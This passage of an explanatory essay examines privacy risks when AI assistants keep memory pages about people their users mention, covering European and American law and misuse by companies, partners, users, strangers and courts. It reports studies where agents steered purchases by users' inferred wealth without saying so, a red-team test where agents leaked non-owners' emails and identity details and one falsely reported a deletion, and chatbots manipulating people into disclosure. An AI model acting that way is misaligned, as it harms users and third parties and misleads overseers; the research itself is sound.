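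The comparison between an assistant and a friend is weaker, for four reasons. A friend forgets the details of Maya's complaint and may tactfully avoid mentioning it again, but software can retrieve her exact words two years later. A friend hears a few stories, while the assistant can combine the quarrel with bank transfers, calendar entries and other people's emails. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, treats this combination as a danger in itself because scattered facts can together reveal intimate details. Maya's friend also doesn't keep her secrets on an employer's computers or use them to improve a product. Finally, an assistant can act in Maya's name. A friend who wrongly concludes that the sisters have fallen out for good may give bad advice, but an assistant that makes the same mistake might leave Priya off an invitation list.

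Nobody can reasonably forbid Maya's friend to draw conclusions about Priya. The friend's opinion stays in her head, and it may change when the two next meet. If the friend kept a page on each of Maya's relatives and updated it every hour, Maya would probably stop confiding in her. People allow each other to form opinions partly because those opinions are private, vague and changeable, and a written entry that software consults before acting has none of these protections.

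The defender could reply that people have long accepted each of these features separately. A diary is permanent, and an address book holds details about dozens of people who never agreed to be in it. A secretary reads the mail, works for a company, and can send letters in an employer's name, and nobody asks the correspondents for consent.

These precedents show that a record is not wrong just because it is permanent or an outsider has access to it. But each has a limit that the assistant lacks. A diary cannot act on its contents. An address book holds mostly labels, which are easy to check. The secretary is the closest precedent, and is acceptable largely because the job carries duties to use the mail only for the employer's business, keep it confidential, and answer for mistakes. A secretary who read every letter to work out which of the employer's relatives were feuding, and filed the results,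 would go well beyond those duties.

The argument therefore supports a narrower assistant than the one Maya has now. That assistant may use what she tells it about Priya to help her with the task at hand, and may draw tentative conclusions to do so. If the company accepts a secretary's duties, keeping a lasting record of labels and roles is also defensible. Keeping a permanent page of conclusions about Priya's feelings needs further justification, and so does any use of the information for the company's own purposes.

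Giving Priya a veto would go too far, because Maya's account of her own family belongs partly to Maya. Someone who records a former partner's threats, for example, needs to do so without the partner's permission, and the partner may have the strongest reasons to want the record deleted.

### Privacy that depends on other people

Maya's assistant can keep a page about Priya even if Priya refuses to install any assistant herself. This is a problem of interdependent privacy, which means that one person's privacy depends on what other people disclose. In 2013, Gergely Biczók and Pern Hui Chia applied the term to Facebook apps that collected data about a user's friends with only the user's permission. The best-known case became public in 2018. Roughly 300,000 people had installed a personality quiz, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million people,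 by Facebook's estimate.

Economists would call this an externality, because Maya gets the convenience of a connected inbox while Priya bears part of the risk and has no say in the decision. Priya's own caution helps little when she knows many people. Suppose 40 friends and relatives write to her, and each has a 10% chance of using an assistant that reads their mail. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them uses such an assistant is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or more than 98%. Friends tend to adopt the same products, which would lower the chance that at least one of them uses it but raise the number who do if any do.

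Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that information about 3.9 billion Meta users could end up in Muse's memory. That is an upper limit, and most of them probably aren't in it yet, since Muse has only millions of users.

Well before assistants like these existed, researchers had estimated how much a person's friends reveal about them. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) used more than 30 million posts from about 14,000 Twitter users to estimate how well an ideal program could predict a person's next word from that person's earlier posts, from friends' posts, or from both. They first estimated the entropy of the text, which measures how much uncertainty remains about the next word once the earlier words are known. They then used a mathematical result called Fano's inequality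 to convert the entropy into an upper limit on any program's accuracy.

Bagrow and colleagues found that friends' posts alone could supply about 95% of the accuracy available from the person's and friends' posts together. For example, if an ideal program could guess 60 words in 100 using all the posts, it could guess 57 without the person's own. Posts from eight or nine friends were as informative as the person's own. The researchers concluded that it is possible in principle to profile someone who has left the platform. However, the finding concerns word choice in public posts, and the accuracy is an upper limit that a working system might not reach. It does not show that eight friends' messages would reveal whether someone resents her sister.

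Research on assistants still pays little attention to people in Priya's position. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies published up to September 2026 and identified 118 risks that arise when an assistant designed for one person starts to involve others. They also classified the people involved. Of the 123 classifications, 100 were of people who used the assistant, or who communicated with it or with its user through it. Another 15 were of people who were captured by its sensors or encountered its output. Only eight were of people present solely as information, like Priya in Maya's mail.

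Of the 118 risks, 32 had a response that was implemented or tested in the studies, 70 had only a proposed response, and 16 had none. The tested measures for consent mostly limit what cameras and microphones capture. One crops images in shared virtual workspaces before uploading them, and it is the user who confirms the upload. Others filter out the voices of people nearby. None of these measures would let Priya inspect or correct an entry the assistant had derived from text.

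The counts measure what researchers have studied rather than how often each harm occurs. More than half of the 58 studies were preprints. The review also left out legal materials, even though the law already gives people in Priya's position some rights, at least in Europe.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018, though amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 could change some of its rules for AI. The GDPR's definition of personal data includes opinions about a person. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2017, in the case of Nowak, a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam paper. The court held that the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data, even though they were also information about the examiner. By the same reasoning, "Maya and Priya are estranged" is personal data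 about both sisters, whether or not it is true.

The regulation does not apply to what an individual does in the course of "a purely personal or household activity", so Maya can keep a diary about Priya without telling her. But in 2003, under an earlier law, the court refused to apply this household exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had published a web page about her colleagues that anyone on the internet could read. Maya would probably also lose the exemption if she used the assistant to keep notes on her staff.

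The exemption protects Maya but not the company. The regulation still applies to firms that provide the means for household activities, as one of its explanatory passages makes clear. A firm's obligations depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or a processor, which follows a controller's instructions. Meta wrote the instructions for Muse's pages about people and uses de-identified lessons from Muse to improve the product, so it would have difficulty claiming to be only a processor, at least for the second use. No court seems to have settled this question for an assistant's memory.

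A controller that obtains someone's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month who it is, what it is doing with the data and where the data came from. If it uses the data to contact the person, it must tell them no later than the first message. The duty doesn't apply when informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and a company with millions of users would surely invoke this exception. But the assistant often has Priya's email address, which makes the effort small. In 2019 Poland's regulator fined the data company Bisnode because, of the millions of people in its records, it had notified only those whose email addresses it had. A court later upheld only part of the decision.

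A full notice could also hurt Maya. Telling Priya that the company had learned about a family conflict from Maya's messages would reveal what Maya had said in private. The regulation lets governments and courts weigh these competing interests, but it offers no simple way to inform Priya without exposing Maya.

**Legitimate interests.** The company also needs a legal ground for using the data. Maya cannot consent for Priya, because consent has to come from the person the data is about. The company cannot rely on its contract with Maya either, because Priya is not a party to it. The most plausible ground is legitimate interests. This ground applies if the company or someone else, such as Maya, has a lawful interest in the processing, the processing is necessary for that interest, and Priya's interests do not outweigh it, given what she could reasonably expect.

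"Priya is Maya's sister" would probably pass, because most people expect relatives to keep such details and Maya's assistant needs them. "Priya handles their mother's care" also has a good practical purpose. "Estranged" does worse on all three questions, because the party plan needs only a guest list, the inference may well be wrong, and Priya would not expect a company to hold a view on whether she loves her sister. She could also object, and the company would have to stop unless it had compelling reasons to continue.

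A company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to process special-category data, which includes data about health, religion, ethnicity, politics and sexual orientation. It also needs an exception, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has read these categories broadly, holding in a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests that publishing the name of someone's partner could disclose sexual orientation by deduction. An inference can therefore fall into a special category even when the original fact looks harmless. If a user tells the assistant that "Tom drinks heavily", that is probably health data, and Tom has not consented to the company using it.

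Applied strictly, the same rule would stop the assistant from remembering a guest's nut allergy or the mother's hospital appointments, even though those entries protect the people they describe. The regulation allows processing to protect someone's vital interests only when that person is physically or legally unable to consent. A dinner guest can usually consent, so the lawful course is for Maya or her assistant to ask.

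**Access and erasure.** Priya has a right to see data about herself, to correct it and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. To use these rights, she must suspect that the record exists, and the company must be able to find her in its data. If she wrote to Meta, it would have to search millions of private records for the right Priya, which would itself be intrusive. If Meta introduces its promised version of Muse that encrypts everything with the user's key, it will not be able to search at all. That would protect Priya more from the company but leave her less able to correct what it holds.

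Access must not adversely affect the rights of others, so Priya could not simply demand Maya's complaint word for word. The company would have to balance their interests, perhaps by removing Maya's words and confirming only the conclusions recorded about Priya. But in a family, even a summary would often reveal who said what.

Erasure is easier if the assistant has stored each claim separately. "Maya was angry with Priya on the night of 14 May" is about both sisters, but mostly about Maya, who has a strong case for keeping it. "Priya is estranged from Maya" attributes feelings to Priya without evidence from her, so she has a much stronger case for deleting it. If a claim is only one-sided, the right to correction includes adding a statement, such as "Priya says she offered to repay the loan in installments". If the assistant has merged all this into "estranged from her sister Priya (money)",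 the company can only keep or delete the whole entry.

### American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so what Priya can do depends mostly on her state. California's privacy act, one of the stronger ones, counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile, and it lets residents ask what a business has collected about them. But its right to deletion has covered only information that the business collected from the person asking. If everything about Priya came from Maya, Priya might be able to see the entry but not have it deleted.

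American law is stricter about recording. California, for example, generally requires everyone on a confidential phone call to consent before anyone records it. If Maya's assistant had recorded the sisters' quarrel without telling Priya, Maya could have broken the law. But Maya is free to type a summary after the call, and the law gives Priya far less control over that summary, even though it is less accurate than a recording and contains only Maya's side.

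### Notice, opt-out lists and bans

One remedy proposed for people in Priya's position is to notify them, but this works only if they pay attention. If each of 10 million users had 40 contacts, telling every contact once would take 400 million messages, and people would soon ignore them. Leaving this to users is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues note that guidance for wearable AI devices often makes wearers responsible for warning the people around them, and that earlier research casts doubt on whether they can do so in everyday life.

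An automatic line in Maya's emails, such as "An AI assistant reads this inbox", would take less effort and would not reveal anything said in confidence. Priya could then phone about delicate matters instead of writing. But she would have to be the one to change her habits, and the notice would come too late for the years of mail she has already sent.

An opt-out list would let Priya tell the company once that she doesn't want a page in any user's record. California has a similar system for data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since 2026, residents have been able to send one deletion request to all registered brokers. An assistant company would have to match Priya to "my sister" or "P." in millions of accounts, and an assistant that confuses Samir with Samantha would get some matches wrong. The company would also have to keep a register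 of people who value their privacy and want to avoid the company.

A complete opt-out would also remove too much. Maya's assistant could no longer remember Priya's birthday or tell her about a change to their mother's appointment. A better version would stop the assistant from drawing conclusions about Priya but let it keep labels, contact details and agreed tasks. It would still need an exception for a user who is keeping evidence of abuse.

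A ban on sensitive inferences about other people needs no effort from them, which is a large advantage because most will never know they are in a record. Developers could apply the ban when the software saves an entry. The assistant would not store any conclusion about another person's health, sexuality, religion or politics, but could store a fact that someone had stated for a practical purpose. It could save "Guest is allergic to nuts" if the guest had mentioned the allergy when accepting the invitation. It would not save "Tom drinks heavily", because the model inferred that habit from Dev's description of one Saturday, or at most a few.

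The ban would rule out some useful suggestions. If Maya's assistant inferred that Tom had probably stopped drinking, it could no longer suggest a café instead of a wine bar for that reason. Monteiro and colleagues warn against banning whole categories, since their participants' views varied widely within each one, and prefer a restrictive default that users can override. That works for inferences about the user, but for inferences about Tom it would let Maya override the default even though Tom is the one who could be harmed.

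A ban on sensitive categories modeled on European law would also miss "estranged," the entry that has caused Priya the most trouble, because it is not about her health, religion or politics. To cover it, the ban would have to extend to what other people feel about the user. The assistant could still record that Maya was angry and that Priya had not replied to the last two messages, but it would have to leave Maya to decide whether she and Priya were estranged.

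## How a record of relationships can be misused

Even if Maya's record is accurate and everyone in it has agreed to be there, somebody could still use it against her or them, and its accuracy would make that easier. With ordinary personal data, such as an address or a card number, a person can find Maya or spend her money. Her assistant's pages also cover whom she trusts, whom she has quarreled with, who depends on her and what her friends would rather not discuss. Anyone who reads them can influence her, or reach other people through her.

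Unlike accidental disclosure, misuse involves someone who gains from the record. That could be the company that runs the assistant, a person close to Maya, Maya herself, a stranger, or a court or government. Some of these misuses have already happened. Researchers have produced others only in tests, and several are still hypothetical.

### The company that runs the assistant

An advertising profile might show that Maya buys running shoes. Her assistant's record might also show that she buys almost anything Dev recommends, that she feels guilty about leaving her mother's care to Priya, and that she agrees to more late at night. Muse's notes on effective nudges are an example of this last kind of information. A company could make an offer when she is tired, or mention that Dev owns the more expensive model. So far, there seems to be no public evidence that a company has used an assistant's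 record of relationships to steer purchases.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) shows that assistants can steer purchases according to users' wealth without being told to. The researchers ran 325,000 trials in which agents built on 13 models recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or doctoral programs in computer science. For each kind of purchase, the agents always chose from the same 200 options at the same prices.

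The 32 invented users, all called Alex, covered every combination of five traits: rich or poor, senior or junior at work, healthy or chronically ill, settled or recently disrupted, and living in a high-income or low-income neighborhood. A typical request was "I have a meeting in Chicago", which contained no information about Alex's wealth. Depending on the trial, the agent had access to Alex's profile, Alex's email, or neither.

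Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users for every kind of purchase on which they gave enough valid answers. The table shows how much higher the average recommended price was for wealthy users when the agent could look up the full profile:

| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Doctoral program, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
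| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Too few valid answers |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

When the researchers blocked access to the profile, the agents had to infer wealth from the inbox, for example from a quarterly investment report, and the average gap for flights fell to about a third of its earlier size. Reading less mail sometimes made the gap larger. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could open them all. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern, and when limited to two emails, it opened both financial ones in 97% of trials. No model showed a significant gap when it could see only subject lines.

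A more expensive recommendation can suit a wealthy traveler who wants business class, and a poorer traveler may be glad to see cheap fares first. The clearest failure came when users asked for the cheapest flight and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. Models' responses rarely disclosed that anything besides cost had affected the recommendation. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on this request, with gaps of about $20. When users gave a maximum price in dollars, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models.

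Hiding the user's finances also removed most of the gap. Hiding other attributes usually didn't. Hiding employment even raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%, perhaps because the model then relied more on the financial information that remained. GPT-5-nano found the financial information but barely used it when choosing flights, which suggests developers can avoid the problem.

No company asked the models to do this, so the study shows a tendency that an operator could exploit or fail to fix. It tested wealth, not relationships, and each trial was a single request with no long-term memory. A record of relationships would probably give an assistant more clues about a user's wealth. For example, an assistant could learn, without seeing Maya's bank balance, that she could spare $800 for her sister.

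Meta has promised to keep Muse's data out of its advertising system, but this doesn't limit how Muse uses the data when recommending something to buy. The promise also covers only Muse. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its other assistant, Meta AI, to choose advertisements in most countries. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that they would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. Outsiders would find such promises hard to check, because a suggestion that suits Maya's taste can look just like one that exploits it.

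A company can also gain influence by making its assistant feel like a friend. TIME found the line "You are becoming someone" in Muse's instructions, which also prohibit it from calling itself an AI when speaking aloud. Muse's developer may only want to make conversation pleasant, but if Maya sees the assistant as a friend, she is less likely to ask who benefits from its advice.

### People who can open the account

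A partner, parent or employer who knows Maya's password, or can pick up her unlocked phone, doesn't have to break into anything. Specialists in domestic abuse see this often. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) reports on a survey of 175 professionals at German women's shelters and counseling services, who estimated that about half of the women who had come to them in the previous four weeks had faced abuse involving technology. Most often, the abuser signed in to the woman's accounts, used her phone or linked her messaging app to another computer. Bluetooth trackers and hidden spying software were much less common.

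These are observed cases, but the numbers are the professionals' estimates, and those with a special interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer. According to the survey's report, the figures are more likely too low than too high. The abuse it describes involves accounts and phones in general, not assistants' records.

The same sign-in would be more useful to a controlling partner if the account included an assistant. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) describes coercive control as a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that wears down a person's freedom. To isolate someone, a controlling partner has to know whom she would turn to for help. This added danger has not been observed, but pages on each of her friends, with notes on how close they are and what they have argued about, would make that much easier to find out.

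A record of norms could help a controlling partner even if the partner never opened it. *Same violence, different answer* gives the example of a woman whose partner wants to see her location at all times. She asks an AI assistant to write an apology for having refused and a promise to keep her location on. An assistant that models group norms might save "they always share their locations" and later remind her to comply. The rule might pass Bicchieri's test for a social norm, since both people expect it and one may punish a breach. An assistant that learns a couple's rules therefore also has to consider whether to help enforce them.

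The best evidence about chatbots themselves comes from people who choose to share an account. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared subscriptions, mostly to ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 users. Most shared with family, friends or coworkers. The rules they mentioned most often concerned privacy, such as not reading each other's chats, but 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted reading them. A married couple who shared an account disagreed about whether this was allowed.

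After a quarrel with his girlfriend, one man asked the chatbot whether she was at fault. She saw the question and confronted him about how he had worded it. Song and colleagues present this as an example of writing with an audience in mind, so he may have half expected her to read it. A mother read what her child had written after a scolding and wished she hadn't, and office workers joked about a fortune-telling request they had found. All of these cases are observed, but they rely on people's own accounts, and only one involved a confrontation.

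Song and colleagues argue that shared chats differ from a shared Netflix history because they preserve how people reason and feel. A relationship record would collect those feelings under the name of the person they concern. The girlfriend saw one question, but if Priya borrowed Maya's tablet, she could open a page about herself and find every complaint Maya had made about her since March.

*Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026) found that many Saudi parents share a ChatGPT account with their children and monitor what the children ask. It also found that people who bought shared subscriptions from strangers came across medical records, photographs and family messages. A parent with access to a full record of a teenager's relationships could also learn which friend the teenager confides in. This may sometimes protect the teenager, but the teenager would often stop confiding in that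 friend.

Employers have a similar opportunity to misuse these records. Song and colleagues heard of companies where a whole team shared one account, so staff could see each other's questions. No participant described a manager punishing someone over a chat. But an assistant that reads workplace mail might record who is looking for another job or which colleagues support each other against the manager. This is a fairly strong reason to keep such notes out of an employer's reach.

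### The user

Maya can also misuse the record, which would put Priya and Tom at risk. A user who wanted to control a sister could use the page meant to help them get along to choose what to press her about.

People already use chatbots this way without such a page. The podcast episode *Weaponising AI* (2025), with the writer Madison Griffiths, describes abusers who give ChatGPT intimate details about their partners and have it write "performance reviews" that shame and degrade them. The cases are observed ones, but the episode gives no count of them. CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* (2026) summarizes research by the domestic violence charity Refuge with Durham and Swansea universities. The research found that chatbots can help abusers stalk and harass their victims and evade the police.

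The people in the podcast had to supply the details themselves. A proactive assistant with access to the inbox would already have many of those details, including the partner's own words. It might also be biased when reviewing them, since several models sided with the user more often when they had a stored profile.

Developers need a way to test whether their agents would help with this kind of misuse. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) proposes labels for answers that assist tactics such as isolation, secrecy, surveillance and creating dependence. The labels apply to what the agent writes and don't diagnose the user or the relationship. That approach is sensible because a worried daughter and a jealous husband may ask for nearly the same thing.

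A user who wants to profile someone may not need a relationship record. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) turned people's posts into graphs linking the people, places and topics mentioned in them. GPT-4o then used the graphs to infer eight attributes, including income, occupation and relationship status. In a test on synthetic histories, 86.7% of its answers were correct or close enough to count. Two methods that used plain text did slightly better, at 88.7% and 88.3%.

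The graph helped more with long histories. It produced answers for all 208 people in a collection of real Reddit comments, while one of the text methods failed for 64 of them. If the result holds for private chats, Maya could learn a lot about Tom's finances just by giving a model two years of the group's messages, and a page on Tom would mainly save her time.

### Strangers

A stranger who steals Maya's address book gets names and numbers. With her relationship record, the stranger would also know that Priya handles their mother's care and that the sisters are barely speaking. Criminals already pose as relatives in trouble, and these details would make an urgent message about their mother in Priya's name more convincing. Maya would also be less likely to phone Priya to check. This misuse of an assistant's record is hypothetical, but chatbot data has already leaked. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*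 (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) lists incidents in which more than 225,000 OpenAI login details appeared on criminal markets and public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Strangers can also get people to reveal personal information. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested this with chatbots in a randomized trial of 502 people. Each person talked to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three models with four behaviors. Some chatbots behaved ordinarily, while others asked openly for personal details, gave help before asking, or offered sympathy and reassurance while asking. Participants learned the study's full purpose only afterward, when they could withdraw their data.

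All three kinds of prying chatbot collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary ones. More than 90% of the people who talked to the prying chatbots disclosed something, compared with 24% of those who received a voluntary form. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and gave sensitive details less often.

The paper's abstract calls the sympathetic approach the most effective, but the other two collected more information. The sympathetic approach had the advantage of not making people suspicious. They trusted the sympathetic chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones and rarely reported giving false answers. Among 40 people whose false answers the researchers could verify, 33 had talked to a chatbot that asked openly or gave help first, and four to a sympathetic one.

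The trial shows that a friendly manner can hide a harmful purpose, at least in a short conversation between paid participants and an unfamiliar chatbot. It measured what people disclosed about themselves. People might be more careful with a friend's secrets, or they might be less careful because the friend would be the one harmed.

A stranger may be able to get answers from Maya's assistant instead of from Maya. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make personal agents misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, lasting memory and a chat server where they talked with both their owners and other people.

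The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners if nothing looked obviously harmful. One gave such a person a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Another refused a direct request for an identity number but later disclosed it along with bank and medical details. A third treated a request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious and declined it, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

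Shapira and colleagues designed their test to find weaknesses, so it doesn't estimate how often these failures occur. The early-stage software gave the agents very broad permissions, and consumer products with approval steps may do better. The agents also refused some requests, including one to send email under a false identity.

A record of relationships could help with this problem, because an assistant that knows Priya's usual address has a reason to doubt a message from a new one. But if a stranger convinces the assistant that the message is from Priya, the record would also give it a reason to discuss her mother's treatment. Knowing what Priya may be told is useful only if the assistant can verify that it is talking to her.

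### Courts and governments

The best-documented legal demand affected people who had no part in the dispute. In 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output. NNEDV, an American network of domestic violence coalitions, reported in *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025) that the order covered deleted chats and those in Temporary Chat, a mode that many people would assume is private. It warned that abuse survivors may ask chatbots about housing, legal remedies or safety plans, and that an opponent could use those questions against them in court.

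The order is documented, but the harm NNEDV feared rests on argument rather than observed cases. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025. The court later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names gives less protection to a conversation about a family, since relatives can often recognize their own quarrel.

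Governments use chatbot records as well. In October 2025, American prosecutors quoted what a man had asked ChatGPT in a complaint accusing him of starting a fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. A record of relationships would also give investigators a list of his associates, with notes on how close he was to each. No public case seems to involve a demand for an assistant's relationship pages.

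Such pages could be especially damaging in family disputes. Suppose the sisters' mother dies and they disagree about her will. Priya's lawyer obtains Maya's record and finds "estranged from her sister Priya (money)". The entry looks like a neutral observation made long before the lawsuit, although a model inferred it from one angry message. Maya could challenge it, but the original message might no longer exist. NNEDV also notes that ordinary chatbots lack the legal confidentiality that protects conversations with a lawyer or a victim's advocate.

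### Which defenses stop whom

Each common defense works against some of these people and does little against the others. In the table, "separate profiles" means a locked profile for each person who shares an account or device.

| Who might misuse the record | Encryption with the user's own key | Storage on the user's device | Short retention | Separate profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Can't read stored pages, but its assistant can still steer | Much the same | Has less to learn from | No effect |
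| Someone with the user's login or phone | No effect | No effect | Can't read as far back | Shut out, unless they can demand the code |
| The user | No effect | No effect | Little effect, since the user can keep copies | No effect |
| Strangers | Can't read what they steal from the company, but can still fool the assistant | Must get into the device or fool the assistant | Find less | Little effect |
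| Courts and governments | Must go to the user instead of the company | Must go to the user | Find less, unless an order to preserve comes first | No effect |

Encryption protects the record well against theft from the company, but a partner with the password can read everything Maya can. Storing the record on a shared family computer could even give easier access to the person she most needs to keep it from. Mireshghallah and Li recommend removing unnecessary personal details on the user's device before sending a request to a larger model. This reduces what the company and the courts can obtain, but the request must still include any details the task needs.

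Companies often keep conversations longer than users expect. When Mireshghallah and Li reviewed companies' policies in autumn 2025, Anthropic was moving to keep consumer chats for five years, or for 30 days if the user opted out of training. It could keep a conversation for up to ten years if the user rated an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default. These policies may have changed since.

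Deletion can also fail without the user knowing. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested reported that it had deleted a secret, but the email was still in the mailbox. When deletion works, removing a few messages may have a large effect. In the Reddit histories, Khan and colleagues traced each inference to about 3% of a person's comments. Removing those comments reduced the success rate more than removing the same number at random. Maya would need a similar tool to find the few messages that reveal the most.

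For shared accounts, Song and colleagues propose letting the person who writes a chat make it private, visible to the group or public, and veto any wider access. They haven't tested this. Some of their participants already protected themselves by deleting chats or opening a separate free account. Such measures should work between considerate relatives, but a controlling partner may demand the passcode or treat a new lock as evidence of a secret. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* therefore advises people to review their signed-in devices and sharing settings first, and to plan for their safety before they change anything.

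None of the four defenses prevents a company from steering its users or a user from manipulating a sister, because the assistant is supposed to have the information used in both cases. Preventing those misuses requires limits on what the assistant does. A tester could give an assistant the same shopping request with and without the user's profile and compare the prices, as Priyanshu and colleagues did. Developers could also train assistants to refuse to help monitor or isolate someone, but the assistants would still need to help people who are documenting abuse.

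### What email and social networks already expose

The evidence partly supports the objection that the record adds little risk. Anyone who opens Maya's email can read about the loan, Facebook has had a list of her friends for years, and courts have long been able to demand letters. The methods that read plain text inferred private facts as well as the graph did, so a thief with Maya's whole mailbox and a good language model could probably reconstruct most of her relationship pages.

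The record helps someone with little time or skill more. A jealous partner who has Maya's phone for three minutes can read a page on each of her friends, but not two years of messages. The assistant also connects accounts she used to keep separate, so a single password may open both her family's messages and her work mail. It may hold things she never told anyone else, such as her asking whether she was wrong to shout at Priya. Unlike a mailbox, it can also answer questions and send messages in her name.

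Someone reading old emails also has to draw their own conclusion. If Priya opened the assistant's page instead, she might believe the conclusion already written there.
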